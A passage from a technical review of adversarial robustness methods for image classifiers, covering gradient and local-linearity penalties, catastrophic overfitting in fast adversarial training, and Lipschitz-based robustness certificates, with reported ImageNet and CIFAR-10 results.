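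The omission becomes an error when the penalty is averaged over a whole data distribution. Moving a boundary changes the share of inputs on each side of it, so the average penalty changes smoothly and has a non-zero derivative. Averaging the derivatives at individual inputs misses that contribution, because it is zero at almost every input. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (Rowan, 2025) isolated this error in a different setting, where the loss contains the squared slope of a network that represents the solution of a differential equation. A ReLU network with 50 units could represent the solution, but training moved it away even when it started there. Estimating the weight gradient by finite differences, which capture the jumps, gave a lower loss and a more accurate solution.

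The clearest evidence that the missing second derivative is to blame comes from penalties on the gradient with respect to the weights, which people use to improve ordinary accuracy. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) compared ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape that multiplies its input t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Without a penalty, networks with either function reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy with ReLU but raised it with GeLU, up to a moderate strength.

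They then changed the second derivative that the software uses, leaving each function's outputs and first derivative the same. Replacing ReLU's second derivative of zero with a narrow bell curve made it perform nearly as well as GeLU. Setting GeLU's second derivative to zero made it perform about as badly as ReLU. A method that measures the slope with a finite step in the weights worked with both functions.

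A gradient penalty can still work with ReLU networks. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) penalises the input gradient of a network that scores generated images. The paper notes that the objective may be discontinuous in the weights, but reports that ReLU networks trained without trouble.

### The activation function tested on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured how replacing ReLU with a smooth function affects adversarial robustness. They took a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, and replaced ReLU with GeLU in one copy and with SiLU, t/(1 + e^(−t)), in another. This destroyed the accuracy, so they retrained both copies for three epochs (passes through the data) and did the same for the ReLU network. They then trained each network for 50 epochs, once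 with an l1 gradient penalty and once with three-step PGD, for an l∞ radius of 4/255. The last column below gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Activation | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| Adversarial training | GeLU | 59.3% | 32.6% |
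| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With a smooth activation, the penalty came within three percentage points of adversarial training. With ReLU, the penalised network performed very badly, even on clean inputs. The experiment gave the loss and ε‖g‖₁ equal weight, which follows from the first-order derivation. A weaker penalty would presumably have done less damage to the ReLU network and given it less protection, but the experiment did not vary the penalty's strength for ReLU.

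Adversarial training hardly depended on the activation here. That may not hold in general, since *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that replacing ReLU with SiLU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raises robust accuracy from 33% to 42.3%. Even so, the input gradient penalty depends on the activation far more than adversarial training does.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues got their strongest result with a Swin Transformer, an image model with attention layers and smooth activations. Trained with the gradient penalty, it reached 77.8% clean accuracy and 51.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 77.2% and 56.1% for three-step adversarial training. At 1/255 the gap in robust accuracy was only 0.4 points. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with ordinary training.

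These settings produced the result:

- The objective gave a weight of 0.8 to the loss and 1.2 to ε‖g‖₁. Because the pixel values had been divided by their standard deviation of 0.225, ε had to be divided by 0.225 too.
- The optimiser was AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a base learning rate of 0.000625, half that of the adversarial training recipe.
- The learning rate warmed up from 0.00001 over five epochs, and the weight of the penalty rose linearly over the same five.
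- Training started from an ordinary pretrained network and lasted 100 epochs, with 532 images per batch.

The optimiser matters because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training. The average l1 gradient norm is in the thousands for ordinarily trained networks and below 100 for robust ones of the same architecture. With a non-adaptive optimiser or too high a learning rate, performance collapsed even in smooth networks. Raising the penalty's weight to 1.4 and lowering the loss's to 0.6 increased robust accuracy by almost one point but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

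Several checks gave evidence against gradient masking. Doubling the number of attack iterations raised the success rate by only 0.02 percentage points. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on adversarial images made for the adversarially trained Swin, but 54% on images made by PGD with the penalised network's own gradients, so those gradients were useful to an attacker. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbation radius grew.

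The remaining gap to adversarial training seems to come from how the network behaves away from the training inputs. The two Swin networks had similar gradient norms at the clean images, but along the path of an attack, both the norm and the loss rose faster in the network trained with the penalty. A penalty computed only at the input does not directly prevent this.

The method also worked on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where a small residual network reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% AutoAttack accuracy. With three-step adversarial training, the same network reached 69.8% clean accuracy and 42.1% AutoAttack accuracy.

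### An earlier success with ReLU

Five years earlier, Finlay and Oberman had reported that the penalty was competitive with adversarial training, and their networks did use ReLU. On CIFAR-10 they trained a 34-layer ResNeXt, a kind of residual network, with the finite-difference version of the squared l1 penalty. They attacked 1,000 test images with PGD and three methods chosen to get around gradient masking, and counted the best attack on each image. Their error rates convert to these accuracies:

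| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman put the advantage of adversarial training at about 5 points. That is fair for the network trained at 2/255, but at 8/255 the better adversarially trained network leads by almost 13 points. But the penalty kept more clean accuracy than that network and took less than half the training time.

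The claim for l2 robustness is weaker. The network with the strongest penalty had a mean adversarial distance of 0.81, against 0.74 for the better of the adversarially trained networks, but that network was trained against l∞ attacks.

Finlay and Oberman trained a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 33 to 34 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. With λ = 1, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 47% of images under attack at 2/255, and for 4% at 8/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count only the top prediction and use 4/255, so the two ImageNet results cannot be compared directly. Finlay and Oberman also had no adversarially trained ImageNet network for comparison.

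The finite difference probably explains much of the apparent conflict. The loss at x + hd is a continuous function of the weights. If a region boundary lies between x and x + hd, moving it changes the penalty, and ordinary backpropagation computes that change correctly, while double backpropagation at x alone does not. Training the same ReLU network with both versions at equal strength would settle the question, but neither paper does this. Until then, the finite-difference version is the safer choice for a ReLU network. If the architecture can still be changed, a smooth activation is safer still, though the network then has no linear regions and loses the exact calculations they allow. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) also prefers smoother activations to an explicit Jacobian penalty, because of the computation the penalty requires. That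 paper aims to stabilise explanations of a network's predictions.

### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, do without the input gradient altogether. Their starting point is that ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 for a layer's input vector z. Taking absolute values turns z into a vector of the same length, and a Householder reflection, which mirrors space in a hyperplane, can do the same. So for a suitable unit vector v, which depends on z,

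ReLU(z) = z − v(v·z).

Substituting this into every layer and multiplying out splits the network into a fixed affine map, which is the network with all its ReLUs removed, and an input-dependent correction. The rank of the correction is at most the number of hidden layers, so near a given input it responds to only a few directions. The training step is as follows:

1. At each hidden layer, compute ReLU(z) − z, the part that the ReLU changed.
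2. Pass this vector through the remaining layers without their ReLUs, to get a vector φ of class outputs.
3. Add γφ to the network's outputs, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalise the loss of the result against the network's own unperturbed prediction.

This penalty depends on values rather than slopes, so it is continuous in the weights and ReLU's missing second derivative causes no problem. But it can fail to penalise sensitivity in the fixed affine map. In the small network at (1, 0.2), both units are active, and ReLU(z) − z and φ are both zero. The penalty then tests no perturbation, although a change of 0.30 would remove the margin.

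On an MNIST network, the correction covered seven of the 784 input directions. Removing those seven from successful adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Training took as long as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack at an l2 radius of 2% of the image's length, the method had 98.97% accuracy, against 99.02% for 40-step adversarial training. Johnson and Rim call this parity, but the undefended network still had 98.63%, so there was little to gain. At a radius of 15%, accuracy was 60.3% for their method, 76.0% for adversarial training and 17.5% for the undefended network. They report no results beyond MNIST, and the method does not certify robustness.

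*DREG* (2026) penalises the derivatives of individual layers and finds that this works consistently better as a general-purpose regulariser than penalising the input gradient. It argues that individual layers can amplify and distort the signal even when the overall slope stays small. While the activation pattern is fixed, only the overall slope matters for robustness, but layers whose effects cancel at x may stop cancelling once a few units switch on or off.

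Other work constrains the direction of the gradient. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains the loss gradient to point along the input vector, so that perturbations at right angles to the input leave the loss unchanged to first order. An attacker in the usual threat model can still move along the input vector, and the largest first-order increase in loss under an l2 bound of ε is still ε‖g‖₂, whatever the direction of the gradient g. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nevertheless got substantial robustness from direction alone. Their Swin network, trained to align the gradient of a class output with the edges in the image, reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved.

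### Larger outputs, smaller gradients

A small loss gradient does not imply a robust decision, with any activation function. In the small network, take the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. Its gradient is the margin's gradient times −1/(1 + e^m). Now multiply both class outputs by ten, which changes no decision anywhere:

| At (1, 0.2), under l∞ | Original outputs | Outputs × 10 |
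|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.9 | 9 |
| l1 norm of the margin's gradient | 3 | 30 |
| l1 norm of the loss gradient | 0.867 | 0.0037 |
| First-order estimate of the worst loss at radius 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.0016 |
| Actual worst loss at radius 0.4 | 0.85 | 3.05 |
| True robust radius | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The penalty falls by a factor of more than 200, but the network is exactly as robust as before. The first-order estimate fails because it uses only the slope at the input, where the margin is 9 and the logistic loss is nearly flat. It doesn't account for how steep the loss becomes at negative margins.

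In general, multiplying the outputs by s changes the norm of the loss gradient to s‖∇m‖_q / (1 + e^(sm)), which falls as s grows once sm exceeds about 1.28. Increasing s also lowers the ordinary cross-entropy on correctly classified inputs, but on misclassified inputs it raises both the cross-entropy and the gradient norm. The risk is therefore greatest when the network classifies nearly all its training data correctly.

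Defensive distillation, an early defence, failed in this way. It divides the outputs by a constant during training and omits the division afterwards. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it with a constant of 50. The loss gradients of the distilled networks often vanished, so the one-step attack left the images unchanged, but the distilled networks still misclassified adversarial images made for other networks.

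The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 studied by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues may show the same effect on a small scale. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of these. Their average l1 gradient norm was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the other images.

These diagnostics reveal the problem:

- The decision distance does not depend on the scale of the outputs. It is 0.30 in both columns above, although for a deep network it is usually only an estimate of the robust radius.
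- The gradient of the loss computed for the rival class grows as the ordinary one shrinks. In the example its l1 norm rises from 2.13 to 30. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the same pattern in distilled networks, while both gradients stayed moderate in networks trained with the penalty.
- An attack that lowers the margin directly, or that divides the outputs by a constant first, does not depend on the flat part of the loss.
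- Transferred adversarial images and attacks that use no gradients should not do better than attacks on the network's own gradients.

This shortcut does not lower a Jacobian penalty, because multiplying the outputs by ten raises ‖J‖_F² from 7 to 700. However, dividing the outputs by ten lowers it to 0.07 and again leaves the radius at 0.30. The division also raises the logistic loss from 0.34 to 0.65, which limits how far training can shrink the outputs. When tuning either penalty, it is better to track the decision distance than the penalty itself.

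### What gradient bounds need before they become guarantees

Finlay and Oberman also use gradients to estimate how robust each image is, and they apply their bounds to the margin, which avoids the flat part of the loss. Let L be the greatest dual norm that the margin's gradient takes at any input. Let ω(r) be the most by which the margin can fall below its linear approximation after a perturbation of size r, again at any input. They prove that a correct decision at x cannot change within radius r if either of these conditions holds:

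- m / L ≥ r;
- (m − ω(r)) / ‖∇m‖_q ≥ r, with the gradient taken at x.

Both constants are easy to compute for the small network. The largest l1 norm of its gradients is 3, so the first condition guarantees a radius of 0.9/3 = 0.30, which is the true radius. The largest departure from linearity occurs when unit 2 switches, which gives ω(r) = 2r. The second condition then becomes (0.9 − 2r)/3 ≥ r and guarantees a radius of 0.18.

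For deep networks, Finlay and Oberman estimate L and ω by sampling inputs and perturbations and extrapolating from the largest values found. An estimate that is too low makes the guarantee false, and their figures show that this happened. For the CIFAR-10 network with λ = 0.1, 80.6% of images met the second condition for safety at 2/255, but only 75.1% were still correctly classified under their attacks. They call the bounds heuristic and acknowledge that the bounds fail on some images. No image met the first condition under l∞.

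Such a bound becomes a guarantee only if a proved upper limit replaces the sampled maximum. The limit need only hold on the perturbation set around x, but it must cover every activation pattern that occurs there, including those the samples miss. If no unit changes state within radius r of x, the departure from linearity is zero and the second condition reduces to the linear-region guarantee.

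## Penalising departures from local linearity

The gradient at an input predicts the loss further away only if the gradient stays roughly constant along the way. A gradient penalty does not ensure this. Another family of penalties therefore measures how far the loss departs from linearity within the perturbation set.

### The local linearity error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the bending by what can be called the *local linearity error*. With g the gradient of the loss ℓ at x, it is

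γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ|,

the largest gap anywhere in the perturbation set between the loss and its linear prediction. A bound on the worst-case loss follows almost at once. For any δ in the set,

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = g·δ + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ].

The bracket is at most γ(ε, x) in absolute value, and Hölder's inequality limits g·δ to ε‖g‖₁, so

max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ(ε, x).

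The first two terms on the right are the first-order estimate that justifies a gradient penalty, and γ bounds its error. Qin and colleagues assume a differentiable loss, but the derivation uses only the gradient at x, so it also holds for a ReLU network at any input that isn't on a region boundary.

The new term penalises scaling up the network's outputs, which can reduce a gradient penalty without making the network more robust. Multiplying the small network's outputs by ten shrinks the loss gradient but raises the local linearity error at radius 0.4 from 0.17 to 3.05.

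### What bends in a ReLU network

Inside a linear region the class outputs are affine, so their second derivatives are zero. The loss still bends there, because cross-entropy is a curved function of the outputs. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, is

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J,

where J is the Jacobian of the outputs and p the vector of predicted probabilities. The other source of bending is the jump in J when the input crosses into another region. Second derivatives at a single point miss these jumps completely, so a useful measure of curvature has to compare points a finite distance apart.

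The small network has both kinds of bending. At (1, 0.2) both units are active, and the linear prediction for the margin after a perturbation δ is 0.9 + δ₁ + 2δ₂. Unit 2 switches off once δ₁ − δ₂ falls below −0.3. No perturbation of size 0.15 or less can do this, so the margin is exactly linear up to that radius. Beyond it, z₂ can be negative, and the true margin is then |z₂| below the prediction. This gap is at most 2r − 0.3 at radius r, for r up to 0.40. At radius 0.20 the largest gap is therefore 0.10, at (0.8, 0.4), where the prediction is 1.10 and the true margin is 1.00.

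At radius 0.15 the logistic loss already has a local linearity error of 0.022, although the margin is still perfectly linear. At radius 0.20 the error is 0.040, attained at (0.8, 0), where no unit has switched. The bound on the worst-case loss is then 0.341 + 0.173 + 0.040 = 0.554, which happens to equal the exact worst-case loss. In a deep network with thousands of boundaries near every input, the jumps should matter much more than they do here.

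### CURE, a penalty on curvature

Adversarial training makes the loss much closer to linear around the data. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned ordinary networks on adversarial examples and found that the large eigenvalues of the Hessian fell sharply. They then penalised curvature directly, without adversarial examples, to test whether low curvature causes robustness or only accompanies it.

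They give a theoretical reason to expect an effect, for a loss that is exactly quadratic near x. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the decision and ν > 0 the largest eigenvalue of H. A perturbation of l2 length r raises the loss by at most ‖g‖₂r + νr²/2. Setting this equal to c and solving for r shows that the smallest successful perturbation has length at least

(‖g‖₂/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1).

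With ‖g‖₂ = 1 and c = 1, this length is close to 1 when the curvature ν is tiny and 0.5 when ν = 4. So curvature can halve the guaranteed distance without any change in the slope.

Their penalty, CURE, works as follows:

1. Compute g, take the sign of every entry, and scale the result to l2 length 1. Call this direction z.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss again at x + hz.
3. Add a multiple of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂² to the loss.
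4. Backpropagate to the weights, which takes double backpropagation because the penalty contains gradients.

For very small h, the difference of gradients is about hHz. With a larger h, it also includes the jumps at the region boundaries between the two points. Checking only one direction risks missing curvature in others, but the risk is reasonable because only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian were large and the gradient pointed partly along the direction of greatest curvature (the average cosine was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after).

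Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs, increasing the step length h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. They gave the penalty a weight of 4 for a ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet. The paper gives the pixel scale as 0 to 255, which anyone copying these settings should check. On that scale, a step of length 1.5 would move each of the 3,072 values by only 0.027, about 1/300 of the attack radius of 8. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same step would move each value by 6.9/255, close to the attack radius, so the experiments probably used that scale.

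On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. The WideResNet reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The paper calls these results comparable, which is generous, though CURE needed only two backward passes to compute the penalty. The WideResNet's robustness did not appear to come from gradient masking. Its accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 PGD steps, and an attack that uses no gradients was less effective than PGD, reducing accuracy only to 44.5%.

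### LLR, a search for the worst departure

CURE tests one direction, whereas the bound on the worst-case loss concerns the whole perturbation set. Qin and colleagues search that set for the point δ* where the linear prediction is most wrong. Their local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds two terms to the loss:

λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|.

One training step runs as follows:

1. Start δ at a random point in the perturbation set.
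2. Compute the gradient of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ| with respect to δ, with g fixed.
3. Move δ in the direction that widens the gap, and clip it back into the perturbation set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Use the final δ as δ* in both penalty terms, and update the weights.

Penalising the linearity error usually limits the steepness of the loss too, because a perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities much usually also bends the cross-entropy. The term with μ is for the rare case where the loss is steep but straight, and so has no linearity error. Qin and colleagues show that |g·δ| is at most the square root of (2/p_y)(γ + e), where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. The bound is weak when p_y is close to zero, because the loss on badly misclassified inputs is steep and nearly straight. Removing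 the μ term lowered accuracy under attack from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

These settings produced the main results:

- On ImageNet at 4/255, the search took two steps, with weights of 3 on the ordinary loss, λ = 3 and μ = 6. The radius grew from zero over the first 20 epochs.
- On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the search took 10 or 15 steps depending on the network, with weights of 2 on the loss, λ = 4 and μ = 3. The radius grew over 15 epochs.
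- Batch normalisation used the statistics of the clean inputs for the perturbed ones too.
- The activation was softplus, log(1 + eᵗ), a smooth version of ReLU. Qin and colleagues chose it because they wanted a smooth loss.

Because of the last setting, none of the LLR results show how the method performs with ReLU. The penalty contains g, so ReLU's missing second derivative causes the same problem for its weight update as for that of a gradient penalty, although the term ℓ(x + δ) is unaffected.

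### The ImageNet result of 2019

LLR's best-known result is an attacked accuracy of 47.0% on ImageNet at 4/255, from a ResNet-152 with 72.7% clean accuracy. Qin and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152 had 39.7% attacked accuracy and 69.2% clean accuracy. Training on 128 of Google's TPUv3 cores took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. LLR had no such advantage at 16/255, where every network they tested was below 8% under attack and LLR's clean accuracy was only 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training.

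The 47.0% on ImageNet was measured on the first 1,000 test images, using an attack that pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A stronger attack, which tries every wrong class in turn, would have taken up to several days on 50 graphics processors. On CIFAR-10, this stronger attack lowered LLR's accuracy from 53.0% to 51.1% and adversarial training's from 54.0% to 48.8%. So the ImageNet figure is probably a little too high, but LLR's lead over adversarial training might well have survived the stronger attack. It is unclear how much of the 47.0% would remain under AutoAttack, which appeared a year later.

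Later models have surpassed this result. The Swin networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues scored above 50% under AutoAttack at the same radius with either adversarial training or a gradient penalty. Much of that gain may come from the newer architecture and training recipe.

The fivefold speed-up also depended on comparing LLR with adversarial training that used 30 PGD steps per update. In Qin and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 experiments, four steps gave almost the same robustness as sixteen (45.9% and 46.1%). Adversarial training with one or two steps gave 0%, and this failure was the main argument for LLR. But *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports 48.4% from two-step training on a smaller network, using a different learning-rate schedule and a step size of half the radius. LLR with two search steps had reached 44.5%, though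 under a different attack.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with very few attack steps can fail suddenly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. This collapse is called *catastrophic overfitting*, and it looks like a large improvement to anyone who monitors only accuracy under the training attack.

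FGSM finds the exact worst case if the gradient is constant throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how nearly this held during training by measuring the cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. From then on, FGSM no longer found inputs close to the worst case, and training on its output could not repair the network. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined collapsed networks along the direction of the training attack. A network trained at 8/255 was much less accurate after an FGSM step of 2/255 than after one of 6/255, so it had fitted the size of the perturbation as well as its direction.

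The failure can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with one convolutional layer of four filters and traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector. The filter's units were mostly inactive on clean images, but slight noise activated nearly half of them. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. This suggests that a ReLU network can lose linearity because of a group of unstable units with large weights.

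A popular remedy is to start FGSM from a random point in the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the perturbations. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD was 36.4% for plain FGSM training, 45.6% with a random start, and 45.4% with no random start but a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. At a radius of 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse.

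### GradAlign

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, adds the penalty

λ[1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

to FGSM training, where η is a random point in the perturbation set. For CIFAR-10 they used λ = 0.2 at 8/255 and λ = 2 at 16/255. At the larger radius any value from 0.25 to 4 worked nearly as well, while smaller ones let some runs collapse. These are their averages over five runs, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and without early stopping:

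| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| Two-step PGD | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

GradAlign made training about three times as slow as plain FGSM. Two-step PGD is the better choice at 8/255, since it is slightly more robust and needs only about one and a half times as many gradient computations as FGSM. The penalty is worth the extra training time at 16/255, where two-step PGD usually collapses too. However, GradAlign's 28.9% accuracy against PGD attacks at 16/255 overstates its robustness, because AutoAttack lowered it to 20.6%. On ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse and the penalty brought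 no gain.

The cosine ignores the size of the gradient, so even a steep linear classifier gets a perfect score, and GradAlign can't make a network robust without adversarial training. Other penalties can support adversarial training in the same way. When added to FGSM training at 8/255, CURE gave 47.3% and a squared l2 gradient penalty gave 46.7%, both close to GradAlign's result. At 16/255, CURE gave 25.4%, but the gradient penalty averaged only 13.6% and varied widely between runs.

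GradAlign and CURE both compare gradients, so with ReLU their weight updates don't account for the effect of moving a region boundary. They still worked on ReLU networks, probably because the jump in slope at a boundary depends on the weights into and out of the unit that switches, and ordinary backpropagation can shrink those weights even though it can't compute which way to move the boundary. In the four-filter network, shrinking the edge detector's weights would have been enough.

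### ELLE and other cheaper methods

Double backpropagation accounts for much of the computation GradAlign requires. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced ELLE in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. It avoids double backpropagation by using only values of the loss. ELLE draws two random points in the perturbation set and a third on the line between them, then penalises the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated from the losses at the other two. If the loss is linear, the difference is zero. The penalty contains no gradients, so ReLU's missing second derivative isn't a problem either.

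*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) instead adds Qin and colleagues' linearity error to single-step training, with a weight of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, this gave 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 44.1% and 3.3 minutes for GradAlign, and 43.4% and 5.4 minutes for seven-step PGD.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the training recipe. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods with the same architecture and schedule. These are some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs of 100 epochs:

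| Training | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.8% | 47.2% | 32.5% | 2,943 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 |

(Plain FGSM is above zero because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images.)

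ELLE's AutoAttack results have a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce. By the same arithmetic, the failed run would have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD, so PGD alone would have made a nearly defenceless network look passable. Teymourian and colleagues report that ELLE stayed robust on medical image sets where many other single-step methods failed, though it used more time or memory. The penalty can therefore work, but it may need tuning for each setting, and its results are worth checking with AutoAttack over several runs.

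N-FGSM adds random noise from a range wider than the perturbation set before taking the FGSM step. It matched GradAlign in about a third of the time, without a linearity penalty. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, had arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They found that aligning the class outputs instead of the gradients halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise.

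Teymourian and colleagues also use no penalty. Their method, SORA, compares the gradients before and after the FGSM step and takes shorter steps when they differ. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 1.9%. They credit both the random variation in step size and the adaptation, but in their tests removing the random variation barely changed PGD accuracy (45.6% to 45.4%), while removing the adaptation cut it to 17.2%.

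Ordinary single-step training already computes both gradients, so their cosine can serve as a warning signal for any such method with almost no extra computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before the FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

### Is linearity necessary?

There is good evidence that keeping the loss close to linear is enough to prevent the collapse. If the gradient is constant on the perturbation set, FGSM solves the inner maximisation exactly, so training cannot lower the loss on FGSM examples without also lowering the worst-case loss. With GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at radii up to 32/255, or at 8/255 in runs of up to 200 epochs.

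High local linearity doesn't seem to be necessary to prevent the collapse, though. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments at 16/255 that it may be sufficient, but that a network can avoid the collapse without it. The evidence is thin, because the experiments used one five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 test images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs support the same conclusion, since the cosine declined gradually at 2/255 and 4/255 without a collapse. The success of noise is weaker evidence, because noise may keep the loss fairly linear as a side effect, but it does show that an explicit linearity penalty is unnecessary in some settings.

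### Why these penalties give no certificate

The bound on the worst-case loss holds for the true maximum γ(ε, x), which training only estimates. A search by gradient steps can miss the worst point, and the bound may then be false, as it may be with Finlay and Oberman's sampled constants. When Qin and colleagues trained a network with a single search step, it had 93.0% accuracy on clean inputs but 1.6% under their strongest attack. CURE, GradAlign and ELLE test one direction or a few random points instead of searching.

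The small network shows how an estimate goes wrong. At radius 0.20, lowering both inputs equally, as the strongest attack does, never switches a unit, so a test in that direction finds no departure of the margin from linearity. The true maximum is 0.10. With the exact maximum of 2r − 0.3, the decision is safe as long as

0.9 − 3r − (2r − 0.3) > 0,

which proves robustness at every radius below 0.24. The linear-region guarantee stops at 0.15, and the true radius is 0.30.

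One line of algebra gives the exact maximum for two units. LLR, CURE, GradAlign and ELLE compute neither the exact maximum nor a proven upper bound on it for a deep network, so they do not certify robustness.

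## Bounding the Lipschitz constant

A proven upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant gives a robustness certificate, which local linearity penalties do not. The constant can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering only a given ball. Dividing the margin by an upper bound on either constant gives a radius within which the decision cannot change.

### From slope to safe radius

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved the local version. Let c be the class predicted at x, and let m_j = f_c − f_j be the margin over a rival class j. For a ball of radius R around x, let L_j(R) be the largest value of ‖∇f_c − ∇f_j‖_q at any point of the ball. Then the decision cannot change at any distance below

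min{ R, min over j ≠ c of m_j(x) / L_j(R) }.

This holds for every R, so one can choose the R that gives the largest radius.

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from x to x + δ, where ‖δ‖_p ≤ R:

m_j(x + δ) = m_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m_j(x + tδ)·δ dt ≥ m_j(x) − L_j(R)‖δ‖_p.

The equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and the inequality from Hölder's inequality. The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖_p is below m_j(x)/L_j(R). The radius can't exceed R because L_j(R) bounds the slope only inside the ball.

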